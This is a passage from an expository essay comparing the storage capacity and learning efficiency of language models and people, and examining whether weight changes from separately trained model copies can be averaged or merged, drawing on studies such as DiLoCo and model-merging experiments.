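Allen-Zhu and Li found a lower figure in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using synthetic facts such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." Their models stored 2 bits per weight, even when each weight took up only 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. One likely reason the figure is lower is that the models had to be able to use these facts flexibly, whereas reciting a random sequence only requires continuing it. They also found that capacity depends on the length of training and the quality of the data. Putting the name of the source website at the start of each document raised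 capacity considerably, because the models learned which sites were rich in knowledge. A model trained on ordinary web text may therefore store less than 2 bits of facts per weight.

### Why another study found 0.8 bits

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that their networks could memorize just 0.785 bits per parameter. They needed this figure to study *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. To measure it, they adapted the method of Morris and colleagues. Each example paired four random tokens with an answer chosen at random from 115 options, so each answer held 6.8 bits of information.

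Song and Ye's training settings probably explain the low figure more than their networks' small size alone. The networks had about 5,500 to 21,000 weights, but the smallest network that Morris and colleagues tested, with 80,000 weights, stored 3.9 bits per parameter. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight towards zero, and dropout, which randomly blanked 20 percent of certain internal signals during training. Both make it harder for a network to retain arbitrary details. Training was also much shorter, with fewer than 100,000 updates even on the largest dataset. Their networks learned to give a single answer for each example, whereas Morris and colleagues trained theirs to predict whole sequences.

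Song and Ye present the number as what their networks achieved under these conditions, not as a limit of the architecture. Bits per parameter therefore depends partly on training. An older result also suggests this. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) got about 5 bits per parameter from networks that process their input one step at a time, after tuning the training settings over thousands of runs. They noted a "surprising agreement" with Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because Collins and colleagues counted answers that a network could reproduce, while Bartol and colleagues counted synapse sizes that an observer could distinguish.

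### Guessing a model's size from its knowledge

If facts take up room, a model that knows more obscure facts should have more weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The usual method, inferring size from a model's speed and price, can be off by a factor of two or more.

Li compiled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and kept 1,311 after filtering. Some ask for the founding year of a little-known institution. Others ask for the field of a rarely cited computer scientist, together with one real paper, system, co-author or affiliation. Reasoning doesn't help much with such questions. Someone who can narrow a founding year down to the period from 1500 to 2025 still needs about 9 bits of information to identify it.

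Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and found that the score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). When Li predicted each model's size from a fit to the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. For a closed model, the 90 percent prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so an estimate of one trillion weights has an interval of about 330 billion to 3 trillion.

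That error band is wider than the one for speed and price, and it may still be too narrow for some closed models. Li's figures imply that doubling a model's size raises its score by only about 4.5 percentage points, so a small bias in the score produces a large bias in the estimated size. Developers train many models to refuse questions when their confidence is low, which can lower the score by tens of points. A loss of 15 points would make a model look ten times smaller than it is. Li therefore treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

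The selection of questions also favours the method. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but makes knowledge appear to rise more neatly with model size than it would in a random sample of facts.

A more basic weakness is that the questions contain very little information. At 9 bits each, the 1,311 answers total about 12,000 bits, which a network with 6,000 weights could store at 2 bits per weight. The estimate works only if these facts are a fair sample of everything a model has stored. If a developer trained a model heavily on Wikidata, the public database behind many of the questions, the estimate would overstate the model's size.

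### Comparing the two stores

A model with a trillion weights, at 2 to 3.6 bits each, can hold 250 to 450 gigabytes.

| What the estimate counts | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 1.6 megabytes |
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | 1 billion | 125 megabytes |
| A trillion weights at 2 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 trillion | 250 gigabytes |
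| A trillion weights at 3.6 bits (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 trillion | 450 gigabytes |
| The file of a trillion weights, at 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 1 terabyte |
| 100 trillion synapses at 2 bits | 200 trillion | 25 terabytes |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits (Bartol and colleagues) | 470 trillion | 59 terabytes |

The synapse figures are best compared with the size of the weights file, because both count the states the hardware can be in. By that measure, the brain's capacity is 25 to 59 times larger. Landauer's figure is more comparable to the model's 250 to 450 gigabytes, because both concern information the system can produce when tested. But the model's figure is the most it can hold, whereas Landauer's is what people retain from ordinary life, and nobody has measured the capacity of human memory by filling it.

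In the interview that Digital Scholarship reposted, Hinton said that a chatbot with a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion. This holds up fairly well for factual knowledge. A model filled to capacity would hold 2,000 to 3,600 times the billion bits Landauer estimated for a person, which also fits Hinton's claim elsewhere that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. A model only a tenth full would still hold 200 to 360 times as much as a person. The difference per connection is even greater, since the model can hold a few bits per weight, while a person retains about one bit per 100,000 synapses.

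People may have so few bits per synapse simply because they take in so little, so his conclusion that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections does not follow. By these estimates, people even retain a larger share of what they take in. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is 45 trillion bits of text, of which the model could hold at most 29 billion, or 0.06 percent. Landauer's estimate suggests 7 percent for people. But the model had far too little room for its training text, so this comparison isn't fair either. A fair test would give a person and a model the same experience and compare what they learned.

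The amount a model can store also limits how much its copies can gain by pooling what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a trillion-weight model each read a million unfamiliar tokens, together they gather at most 30 billion bits, about 1 percent of what the model can hold. A million copies could gather 3 trillion bits, enough to fill it. The merged model would then have to discard most of the details and keep the general patterns, unless its developers made it larger. People do not face this limit in the same way, because each person stores knowledge in a separate brain, while copies with identical weights can together hold no more in those weights than one copy can. Copies can also keep notes and look things up, as people do in books.

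### Why capacity does not predict ability

A model that has used all its capacity to memorize random sequences can only reproduce them. Useful ability comes from finding patterns that also apply to cases the model has never seen, and these patterns often take up much less capacity than the examples they come from.

Morris and colleagues found that language models shifted from memorizing text to learning patterns when they ran out of room. Models trained on small amounts of real text mostly memorized it. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions of new text got worse, but once the text exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved quickly. One explanation is that a model with no room left for individual passages has to store what they have in common. With enough training text, the models could complete passages they had trained on no more often than passages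 they had never seen, so even a word-for-word completion need not be a sign of memorization.

Song and Ye found that networks can learn a general method even when they have room to memorize the answers. Their networks learned to divide whole numbers on a clock face with a prime number of hours, such as 113. Memorizing the answers to the 6,328 training problems would take about 43,000 bits, which requires 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they must have found something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had room for the list but still learned the general method straight away, because they could learn it faster than they could memorize. In still larger networks, memorization was faster and came first, so the extra capacity delayed their ability to solve new problems.

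How easily a network learns can matter more than how much it can store. Collins and colleagues compared network designs and found that the simplest had slightly more capacity than the rest. However, it was also one of the two hardest to train to add numbers and match parentheses. In networks with several layers, only more elaborate designs with less capacity could solve these tasks.

The same distinction shows up in commercial models. Li cites evidence that by 2026 developers could get the same results on standard exams from a model with 7 billion weights as they got from one with 70 billion in 2023. Yet across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall, so the space a rare fact takes up stayed about the same.

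## How much experience people and models need in order to learn

Before copies of a model can share a lesson, at least one of them has to learn it. People usually need much less experience than models to learn something new. Estimates of the gap vary by factors of millions because researchers disagree about what counts as experience.

### Words heard and words read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank estimated how much language people encounter as they grow up. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and over 200 million by 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million by 20. A child in a home with little talk hears about a tenth as much, or 6 million words by 5 and some 30 million by 20 without reading. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on 500 billion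 tokens. Frank estimated that models train on between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people encounter.

The gap has since grown. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which argues that most of the difference comes from unfair comparisons, reports that developers now train leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If we treat a token as a word, 40 trillion is 100,000 times what Frank's avid reader takes in by age 20, and over a million times what the young adult from the quiet home has heard. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), also puts the gap at close to a million times.

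These ratios overstate the difference, since 40 trillion tokens teach a model law, chemistry and dozens of languages as well as English. Testing what a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters is more informative. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a harder version. The text includes children's stories, film subtitles and speech addressed to children.

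*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a round in which models could be trained on their text about ten times. The tests included choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, inflecting invented words, and keeping track of which objects were in which box. The most successful entrants changed the network's design or the training procedure. Many others trained their models on easy material before hard material, as a school would, but this was less effective.

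Frank suggests that children may learn from so few words because they can connect words with what they see and feel, and because adults talk with them and adapt to them. Researchers in the competition have tried to give models both advantages, with little success so far. It has remained hard to train models well on pictures with captions. Models that could learn from a larger model's feedback generally scored lower than those trained only on 100 million words of text. These are weak tests of Frank's suggestions, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for handling a cup while someone names it.

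The organisers also wanted to test the models by giving them instructions and examples, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from their context window. They cite earlier work in which the internal machinery for such learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least six times what Frank's avid reader encounters by age 20. Frank points out that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Models trained on little text can pick up a good deal of grammar, but they lack this more general ability to learn. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth round, which keep the same word limits and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

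### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. In slides from 2024, he estimated how much data reaches the brain through the eyes in the first four years:

2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 million gigabytes.

He compared this with a language model's training text of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20,000 gigabytes. By this count, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model.

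*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of these inputs. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes see much the same scene, so together they supply perhaps 1.2 times as much information as one. Training texts have grown to 40 trillion tokens, each with about 4 bits of information. The table applies these corrections to LeCun's estimate for a four-year-old and adds two other ways of counting.

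| What is counted | Child by age 4 | Training text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard, at Frank's upper estimate | 48 million | 40 trillion tokens | Text, about 800,000 times |
| Raw data from the eyes (LeCun) | 1.15 million gigabytes | 20,000 gigabytes | Child, 57 times |
| Information from the eyes, corrected | 86,000 gigabytes | 20,000 gigabytes | Child, 4 times |
| Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second | 0.07 gigabytes | 20,000 gigabytes | Text, about 280,000 times |

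The second and last rows describe the same child but differ by a factor of about 16 million. LeCun counts everything the optic nerves could carry, including repetitive input such as thousands of hours of seeing the same kitchen, while Zheng and Meister count only the information people process in deliberate tasks.

People blind from birth provide some evidence about which count matters. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, believes that over 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet blind people are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight. Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people, many of whom take in far fewer than 200 million words. If the volume of visual data explained why people learn efficiently, blind children would be at a huge disadvantage. But a blind child can still hold a cup while hearing the word, so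 the senses may matter a great deal even though very little of their data does. Byrnes also notes that a fair count would have to include the pictures that developers now use to train models.

### What people know before they start

A newborn's brain has been shaped by a long evolutionary history, while a new network starts with random weights. Frank describes two theories of how evolution prepares children to learn. In one, babies are born with some knowledge of objects, people and events. In the other, their brains are structured to acquire that knowledge quickly. Patel thinks evolution mainly supplied the method and goals of learning, because the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model's weights.

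This inheritance is hard to subtract because an adult's prior knowledge mixes what came from evolution with what the person has learned. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects so that players could no longer guess what anything did, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of these disguises had little effect on a program that learned by trial and error, since it didn't rely on such guesses. The experiment shows how much prior knowledge helps, but not how much of it the players were born with.

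A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles on their own. But the teenager has spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Patel replies that even counting those years, driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Byrnes adds that nobody can yet give a general learning program 18 years of varied experience and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. According to the essay, though, the computer in a car has room for a network less than a thousandth the size of the brain, so the network needs more driving to compensate. That may explain part of the gap, but Byrnes doubts that a bigger computer would be enough.

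Larger models do learn more from each token, though there is a limit to this. The Chinchilla study of 2022 described a model's average prediction error by the formula

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computing power optimally between N and D, the term for weights is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82 times, the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the term for weights altogether. The term for data could then grow 1.82-fold without raising the total error, which would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel gives the figure as about ten and concludes that size alone cannot close a gap of thousands or millions.

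One reader replied on Dwarkesh Patel's site that the formula measures how well a model predicts text, which people do much worse than models. Another suggested that a small reduction in error might greatly improve a model's ability to learn new tasks. Both objections are reasonable, so the limit of ten applies to prediction but may not apply to useful skills.

Developers can also get more from the same data by using more computation on it. In one experiment the essay describes, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. Training on these documents improved question answering by up to about 60 percent as much as having 20 times as much original text would have. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans ahead, beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It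 failed badly at games that require long exploration before any reward. Until recently, developers had little reason to use such methods widely, because more text was cheaper than more computation per token.

### What one attempt can teach

Once a model has learned from text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, where the score for each attempt is often only a pass or a fail. If the chance of passing is p, the average information in the result is

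H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. If it passes 1 percent of the time, a pass is very informative but rare, and a fail tells it almost nothing:

(0.01 × 6.64) + (0.99 × 0.0145) ≈ 0.08 bits.

A worked demonstration of 1,000 tokens, at about 3 bits per token, contains up to 3,000 bits.

| Chance of passing | Information per attempt | Attempts that match one demonstration |
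|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 bit | 3,000 |
| 10 percent | 0.47 bits | 6,400 |
| 1 percent | 0.08 bits | 37,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.011 bits | 260,000 |

If each attempt is also 1,000 tokens long, a model that passes 1 percent of the time has to write 37 million tokens to receive as many bits as the demonstration contains.

Hearing only "right" or "wrong" is less of a disadvantage when there are few possible answers. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's site worked through a question with three possible answers, which the model considers 50, 30 and 20 percent likely. The model gains 1.49 bits on average from learning the right answer, and 0.91 from learning only whether its own guess was right. With a thousand equally likely answers, one labelled example is enough, but a learner who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average.

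Attempts at realistic tasks are much longer than 1,000 tokens. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reasoning models were writing over 10,000 tokens per attempt, and that tasks taking a person an hour or two might need a million. A model would then receive less than one bit per million tokens, compared with about three bits per token when it trains on text. Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. He expects reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks developers choose, but to give them fewer unplanned abilities than training on text did.

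Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested a prediction of this theory, that a small number of adjustable weights should be able to store everything reinforcement learning teaches, because it supplies so few bits. The researchers kept an 8-billion-weight model fixed and trained only about 3 million added weights on mathematics problems. The model improved as much as when they trained all 8 billion. Its 320,000 attempts supplied at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that made 5.3 million attempts, received at most 5.3 million bits, about as much as a dozen novels contain at 3 bits per token.

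In *TinyLoRA*, researchers at Meta adjusted 13 numbers in a model, which then solved 91 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. At 32 bits each, those numbers hold 416 bits, which is too few to teach mathematics, so the model must already have contained nearly everything it needed.

A few bits of information can greatly help a learner that is already close to succeeding. Suppose a model can use 16 methods on a type of problem, only one of which works, and picks among them at random. It solves the problem about 6 percent of the time. Four bits are enough to identify the right method, and with them the model could solve the problem every time.

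*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues on similar grounds that counting bits understates what reinforcement learning achieves. Models sometimes improve noticeably within ten training steps because every bit they receive concerns the task, unlike most bits in ordinary text. The essay also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation provides a signal on every token. This second argument is weaker because the model wrote those attempts itself and so learns nothing new about the world from their text. The only new information is that the attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that too, along with the failures.

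According to the essay, the method works only on models that are already strong and could not teach a model language from scratch. The low number of bits is therefore a minor handicap when a model almost has a skill. A model that lacks the skill completely will hardly ever pass, so developers have to supply demonstrations first. Patel reports that they hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write them. A person who fails at a task can also learn from seeing what went wrong, but a single pass-or-fail result doesn't include that information.

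### When an inefficient learner breaks even

Companies can afford to train models that learn this inefficiently because, like the AI firm Patel imagines, they can spread the cost of training one model over many copies and billions of sessions.

Suppose a person needs 20 hours of practice to learn a task and a model needs 1,000 times as much, or 20,000 hours. Training 1,000 people also takes 20,000 hours. If an hour of practice costs the same for both, copying the model is free, and each copy does as much work as one trained person, the model breaks even at 1,000 copies. With a million copies, the 20,000 hours work out to 72 seconds of practice per copy.

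The number of copies needed to break even is proportional to the cost of the model's practice. If a simulator makes an hour of the model's practice a hundred times cheaper than a person's, 10 copies are enough. If each hour needs an expensive robot and a supervisor, and costs ten times as much as a person's, breaking even takes 10,000 copies. If practice costs the same for both but the model learns a million times less efficiently than a person, it takes a million copies.

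The calculation changes completely if part of the lesson differs from one workplace to the next. Let s be the share that each copy has to learn for itself. The number of copies needed to break even is then

n = 1,000 × (1 − s) / (1 − 1,000 × s).

If s is 0.05 percent, the model breaks even at about 2,000 copies. At 0.1 percent or more, it never breaks even, because each new copy needs at least 20 hours to learn the local part, which is as long as a person needs for the whole task. Sharing a lesson makes up for inefficient learning only if almost all of the lesson is the same everywhere, or if the copies can learn the rest much more efficiently. They often can. For instance, a model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context window, though only for that session.

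Sharing also doesn't help when the experience itself is too rare. If a doctor can learn to recognise a disease from 5 cases and a model needs 5,000, but only 500 cases occur in the world each year, collecting enough cases for the model takes ten years, even if a million copies would use the result. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that people will keep an economic advantage in work that changes faster than developers can retrain models, where automation would also cost more than it saves in wages. For common and stable tasks, it argues that models could replace people quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data. The copies Hinton and Patel describe would therefore have their largest advantage in work that many people do in much the same way.

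### Measuring whether the gap is closing

Higher scores on existing tests cannot show whether models now learn more efficiently, because developers may just have added training data for those tests. Patel suspects that they have mostly done this, and that learning efficiency has improved little in recent years.

A better measurement would start with skills nobody has practised, such as playing newly invented games or using a made-up programming language. Researchers would give people and models the same instructions, examples and feedback, and record how much experience each needed to reach the same score on new problems. As in the test with invented facts, they would check a week later what each had retained. Frank has called for this kind of matched testing between children and models.

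The result would be a ratio: the model might need 500 times as many attempts as a person, for example. Researchers would repeat the test every year with new skills and the latest models. They would also report the computation used, since developers can use more computation to make up for having less data. If the ratio fell from 500 to 50 over several years, models would be closing the gap with people. If it stayed near 500 while scores on familiar tasks kept rising, developers would still be relying on more data.

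Learning from scratch, without first reading trillions of tokens, would need a separate test. The BabyLM organisers already collect the data for one. Entrants submit a saved version of their model after every million words of training up to 10 million, and at wider intervals up to a billion. The organisers compare the order in which models learn words with the ages at which children learn them. If each year's best model reached a given level of language ability after fewer words than the year before, and could also learn a new game from its instructions, models would be getting closer to the way children learn.

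## Whether the learning of separate copies can be combined

Developers already average the weight changes from a model's copies in every large training run. Hinton's and Patel's arguments depend on the same method working for copies that have spent weeks or months in different jobs. In his predictions about continual learning, Patel says pooling many separately updated versions of a model may be harder than updating one customer's version, but he expects developers to manage it. In experiments so far, copies can go a long time between exchanges of weight changes as long as the exchanges continue, but combining the copies only once, at the end, loses much of what they learned.

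### When averaging is exact

Averaging works perfectly for a single step because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. If f₁ to f_N are the errors of N copies on equal shares of the data, then

∇[(f₁ + … + f_N) / N] = (∇f₁ + … + ∇f_N) / N,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each weight. The left side is the gradient for the pooled data. The right side is what the copies get by averaging. They are equal only if every copy measures its slope at the same weights, and after one separate step the copies no longer have the same weights.

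A model with a single weight w shows how averaging separately trained copies can go wrong. Suppose copy A's data strongly favour a weight of 0, with an error of 4.5w², and copy B's data weakly favour 1, with an error of 0.5(w − 1)². The best weight for the pooled data is 0.1. If both copies start at 0.5 and take one training step, moving downhill by a tenth of the slope, A goes to 0.05 and B to 0.55. Their average is 0.30, which is where one copy with all the data would have gone. But if each copy trains until it can improve no further, A ends at 0 and B at 1, and the average is 0.5, because the final weights no longer reflect that A's evidence was nine times as strong as B's.

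### The same detectors in a different order

Copies that start from different weights are harder to combine. One network might tell tigers from leopards with two detectors, one for stripes and one for spots. It subtracts the spot signal from the stripe signal and answers "tiger" if the result is positive. A second network might learn the same two detectors in the opposite order.

| | Detector 1: weights for stripes, spots | Detector 2: weights for stripes, spots | Output weights for detectors 1, 2 |
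|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | +1, −1 |
| Network B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Networks A and B give the same answer for every picture. Averaging their weights produces a network with two identical detectors that respond equally to stripes and spots, and output weights of zero, so its total is always zero. With 1,000 detectors in a layer, the number of possible orders has over 2,500 digits, and two networks trained from different random weights will practically never end up with the same order.

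A shared starting point mostly prevents this. If detector 1 is already turning into a stripe detector when the copies separate, moderate further training is unlikely to make it detect something else. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments that fit this explanation. Combining two networks with entirely separate training histories could ruin their accuracy, while networks that had shared part of their training could be combined safely. Other researchers have written programs that reorder one network's detectors to match another's before averaging.

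### What a shared start leaves unsolved

Even copies with a common origin can drift too far apart. Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *DistP*, analyse this by looking at the signals h inside a network when its weights change by δ:

h(w + δ) = h(w) + Jδ + r(δ).

J lists how strongly each signal responds to a small change in each weight, and the remainder r is the part of the response that Jδ leaves out. Averaging the copies' weight changes δ averages their Jδ terms exactly, but not their remainders. If the remainder grows with the square of the weight change, a copy whose weights have changed ten times as much has a remainder a hundred times as large.

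Averaging also dilutes what only one copy has learned. If one of eight copies learns something that requires a weight to rise by 0.08, and the other seven leave that weight unchanged, the average raises it by only 0.01. If the copies then resume work from the average and that one copy keeps learning the same thing, each round closes an eighth of the remaining gap, and about three-quarters of the change is in place after ten rounds. With 1,000 copies, reaching that point would take more than 1,300 rounds. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would keep the full increase, but if all eight copies had learned the same thing, the weight would rise by 0.64, eight times too much.

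Some lessons conflict outright. One hospital may write dates with the day first and another with the month first. A single model trained on records from both would learn to check which hospital a date comes from. Two copies that each worked in only one hospital would never have needed that check, so neither copy's weight changes would include it.

Researchers have developed several ways of combining copies. Federated averaging, from 2017, lets each copy train on its own data for a while, averages the results, and repeats. A "model soup" averages several versions of a model just once, after training. Task arithmetic, from 2022, subtracts the original weights w from each trained copy's weights wᵢ and adds the differences back to the original, scaled by a chosen factor λ:

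w + λ Σ (wᵢ − w).

A later method, TIES, discards small changes. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example with eight copies, it would keep the full 0.08 because it leaves out the seven copies that changed nothing. When copies change a weight in opposite directions, however, it discards what was learned in the direction with the smaller total.

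### How rarely copies can synchronise

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested how long copies can train separately between exchanges. They trained eight copies of a language model with 150 million weights, which shared their weight changes only once every 500 steps. At their settings, each copy trained on 262 million tokens between exchanges, more than half of what Frank's avid reader encounters by age 20. They also sorted the text by subject so that the copies trained on different material. Plain averaging of the changes worked poorly, so they had to add momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next.

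They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower is better.

| Training after a shared start | Text used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the data per step, exchanging every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, exchanging every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, training eight times as long | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

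The eight copies improved 80 percent as much as one copy that worked eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

Using more than eight copies helped much less. Perplexity fell to 14.96 with 64 copies, but eight copies had already achieved 95 percent of that improvement. The model's limited size may explain this more than any weakness in the averaging. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold about 540 million bits, and even a single copy read text containing far more than that. To separate the two explanations, Douillard and colleagues would have needed to train one model on everything the 64 copies read.

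In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training text fixed and divided it among the copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, the error was 0.2 percent lower than in ordinary training with two copies and 0.3 percent higher with four. Splitting the work raised the error less in larger models and more when there were more copies. Long intervals between exchanges also raised the error less in larger models.

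Training one model in several distant data centres becomes practical when the copies exchange updates infrequently. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a model with 405 billion weights required a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the processors busy half the time. Exchanging updates every 300 steps reduced this to 0.7 gigabits per second.

Google's later version lets copies train without keeping pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes eight copies that send a small part of their weights at every step and carry on without waiting for the others. Models with up to 9 billion weights did about as well as in ordinary training. One with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored 69.8 on a set of language tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

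These results are good evidence for Hinton's scheme as a way to train models, but weaker evidence for Patel's firm. Every copy was learning the same task, predicting text, with the same settings. The copies in the 2023 experiment also went through 128 rounds, so they could relearn in the next round whatever averaging had diluted. A copy that has spent a year nursing can't repeat the year to relearn what a merge lost.

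### Merging specialists once

Model merging is closer to what Patel describes. Researchers train copies of a model on different tasks, usually without any exchange between the copies, and then combine them in one operation.

Yadav and colleagues merged between two and eight specialists made from Google's PaLM-2, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. They scored each merged model against the specialists on the specialists' own tasks, with 1 meaning equally good. For models with 8 billion weights, the score fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. When the specialists came from a version that Google had already trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models generally merged better. On tasks that no specialist had been trained on, merging more than six large instruction-trained specialists beat training one model on all their data. A strong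 model needs to change less to learn a new task, which may be why its copies stay compatible.

A broader set of tests gave worse results. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged specialists in eight language tasks, using five methods and eight base models with up to 14 billion weights (*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*). The merged models typically lost 10 to 25 percent of the specialists' performance, and the loss varied widely between tasks. When they averaged specialists made from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent. On WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9 to 19.7 percent. Guessing would have scored much higher, so the merged model was probably reversing its answers or giving them in the wrong form.

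Cao and colleagues found that the task mattered far more than the merging method in whether a merge failed. Failure had little connection to the number of weights that training had moved in opposite directions in two specialists. A better predictor was how differently the specialists represented the same input in their internal signals. If a signal must take values a distance Δ apart in two specialists, then however their weights are combined, any compromise value is at least Δ/2 from one of the two required values.

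Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite, that merging more specialists helps. They produced 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights from up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming. The average prediction error closely followed

L = L∞ + A / (k + b),

where k is the number of specialists, L∞ is the lowest error that merging can approach, and A and b are constants for a given model size. Merging six specialists gave about 90 percent of the improvement from merging nine. A test with 16 fields followed the same curve.

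Wang and colleagues averaged the error over all nine fields, so each added specialist could bring in a missing field. Cao and colleagues instead compared the merged model with each specialist in that specialist's own field. A merged model can be better overall than any single specialist and still be worse than each one in its own field. Wang and colleagues' specialists had also learned from solutions written by the same AI model, which probably reduced conflicts over style and format.

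By their explanation, averaging cancels more of the random differences between specialists as k grows, and the merged model settles on the average of what the specialists learned. The gain comes from removing those differences, but knowledge that only one specialist has may be lost with them, which is a problem for pooling what copies learn in a million different jobs. If the formula held for much larger numbers, with b close to zero, going from 10 specialists to 1,000 would raise the total gain over a single specialist by only 11 percent. Hinton's ratios would require an increase closer to a hundredfold. An extrapolation from 16 specialists to 1,000 is unreliable, but the curve shows no sign of growth on that scale.

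Copies become harder to merge the longer they train separately. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language specialists improved from 78.2 to 81.9 percent accuracy when they trained for 2,048 steps instead of 256. But with every merging method tested, merging the longer-trained specialists gave results at least 2.4 percentage points worse than merging those trained for 256 steps. Image specialists showed the same pattern. This is a problem for Patel's argument, because the copies that have learned the most on the job would be the hardest to combine.

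Merging also degrades factual knowledge. In several studies, researchers stored new knowledge in an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), each adapter held the contents of one document, and the researchers merged only the adapters each question required. Accuracy was highest with one adapter and fell with each one they added, up to five. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) describes a similar decline under three merging methods for adapters trained on successive batches of experience.

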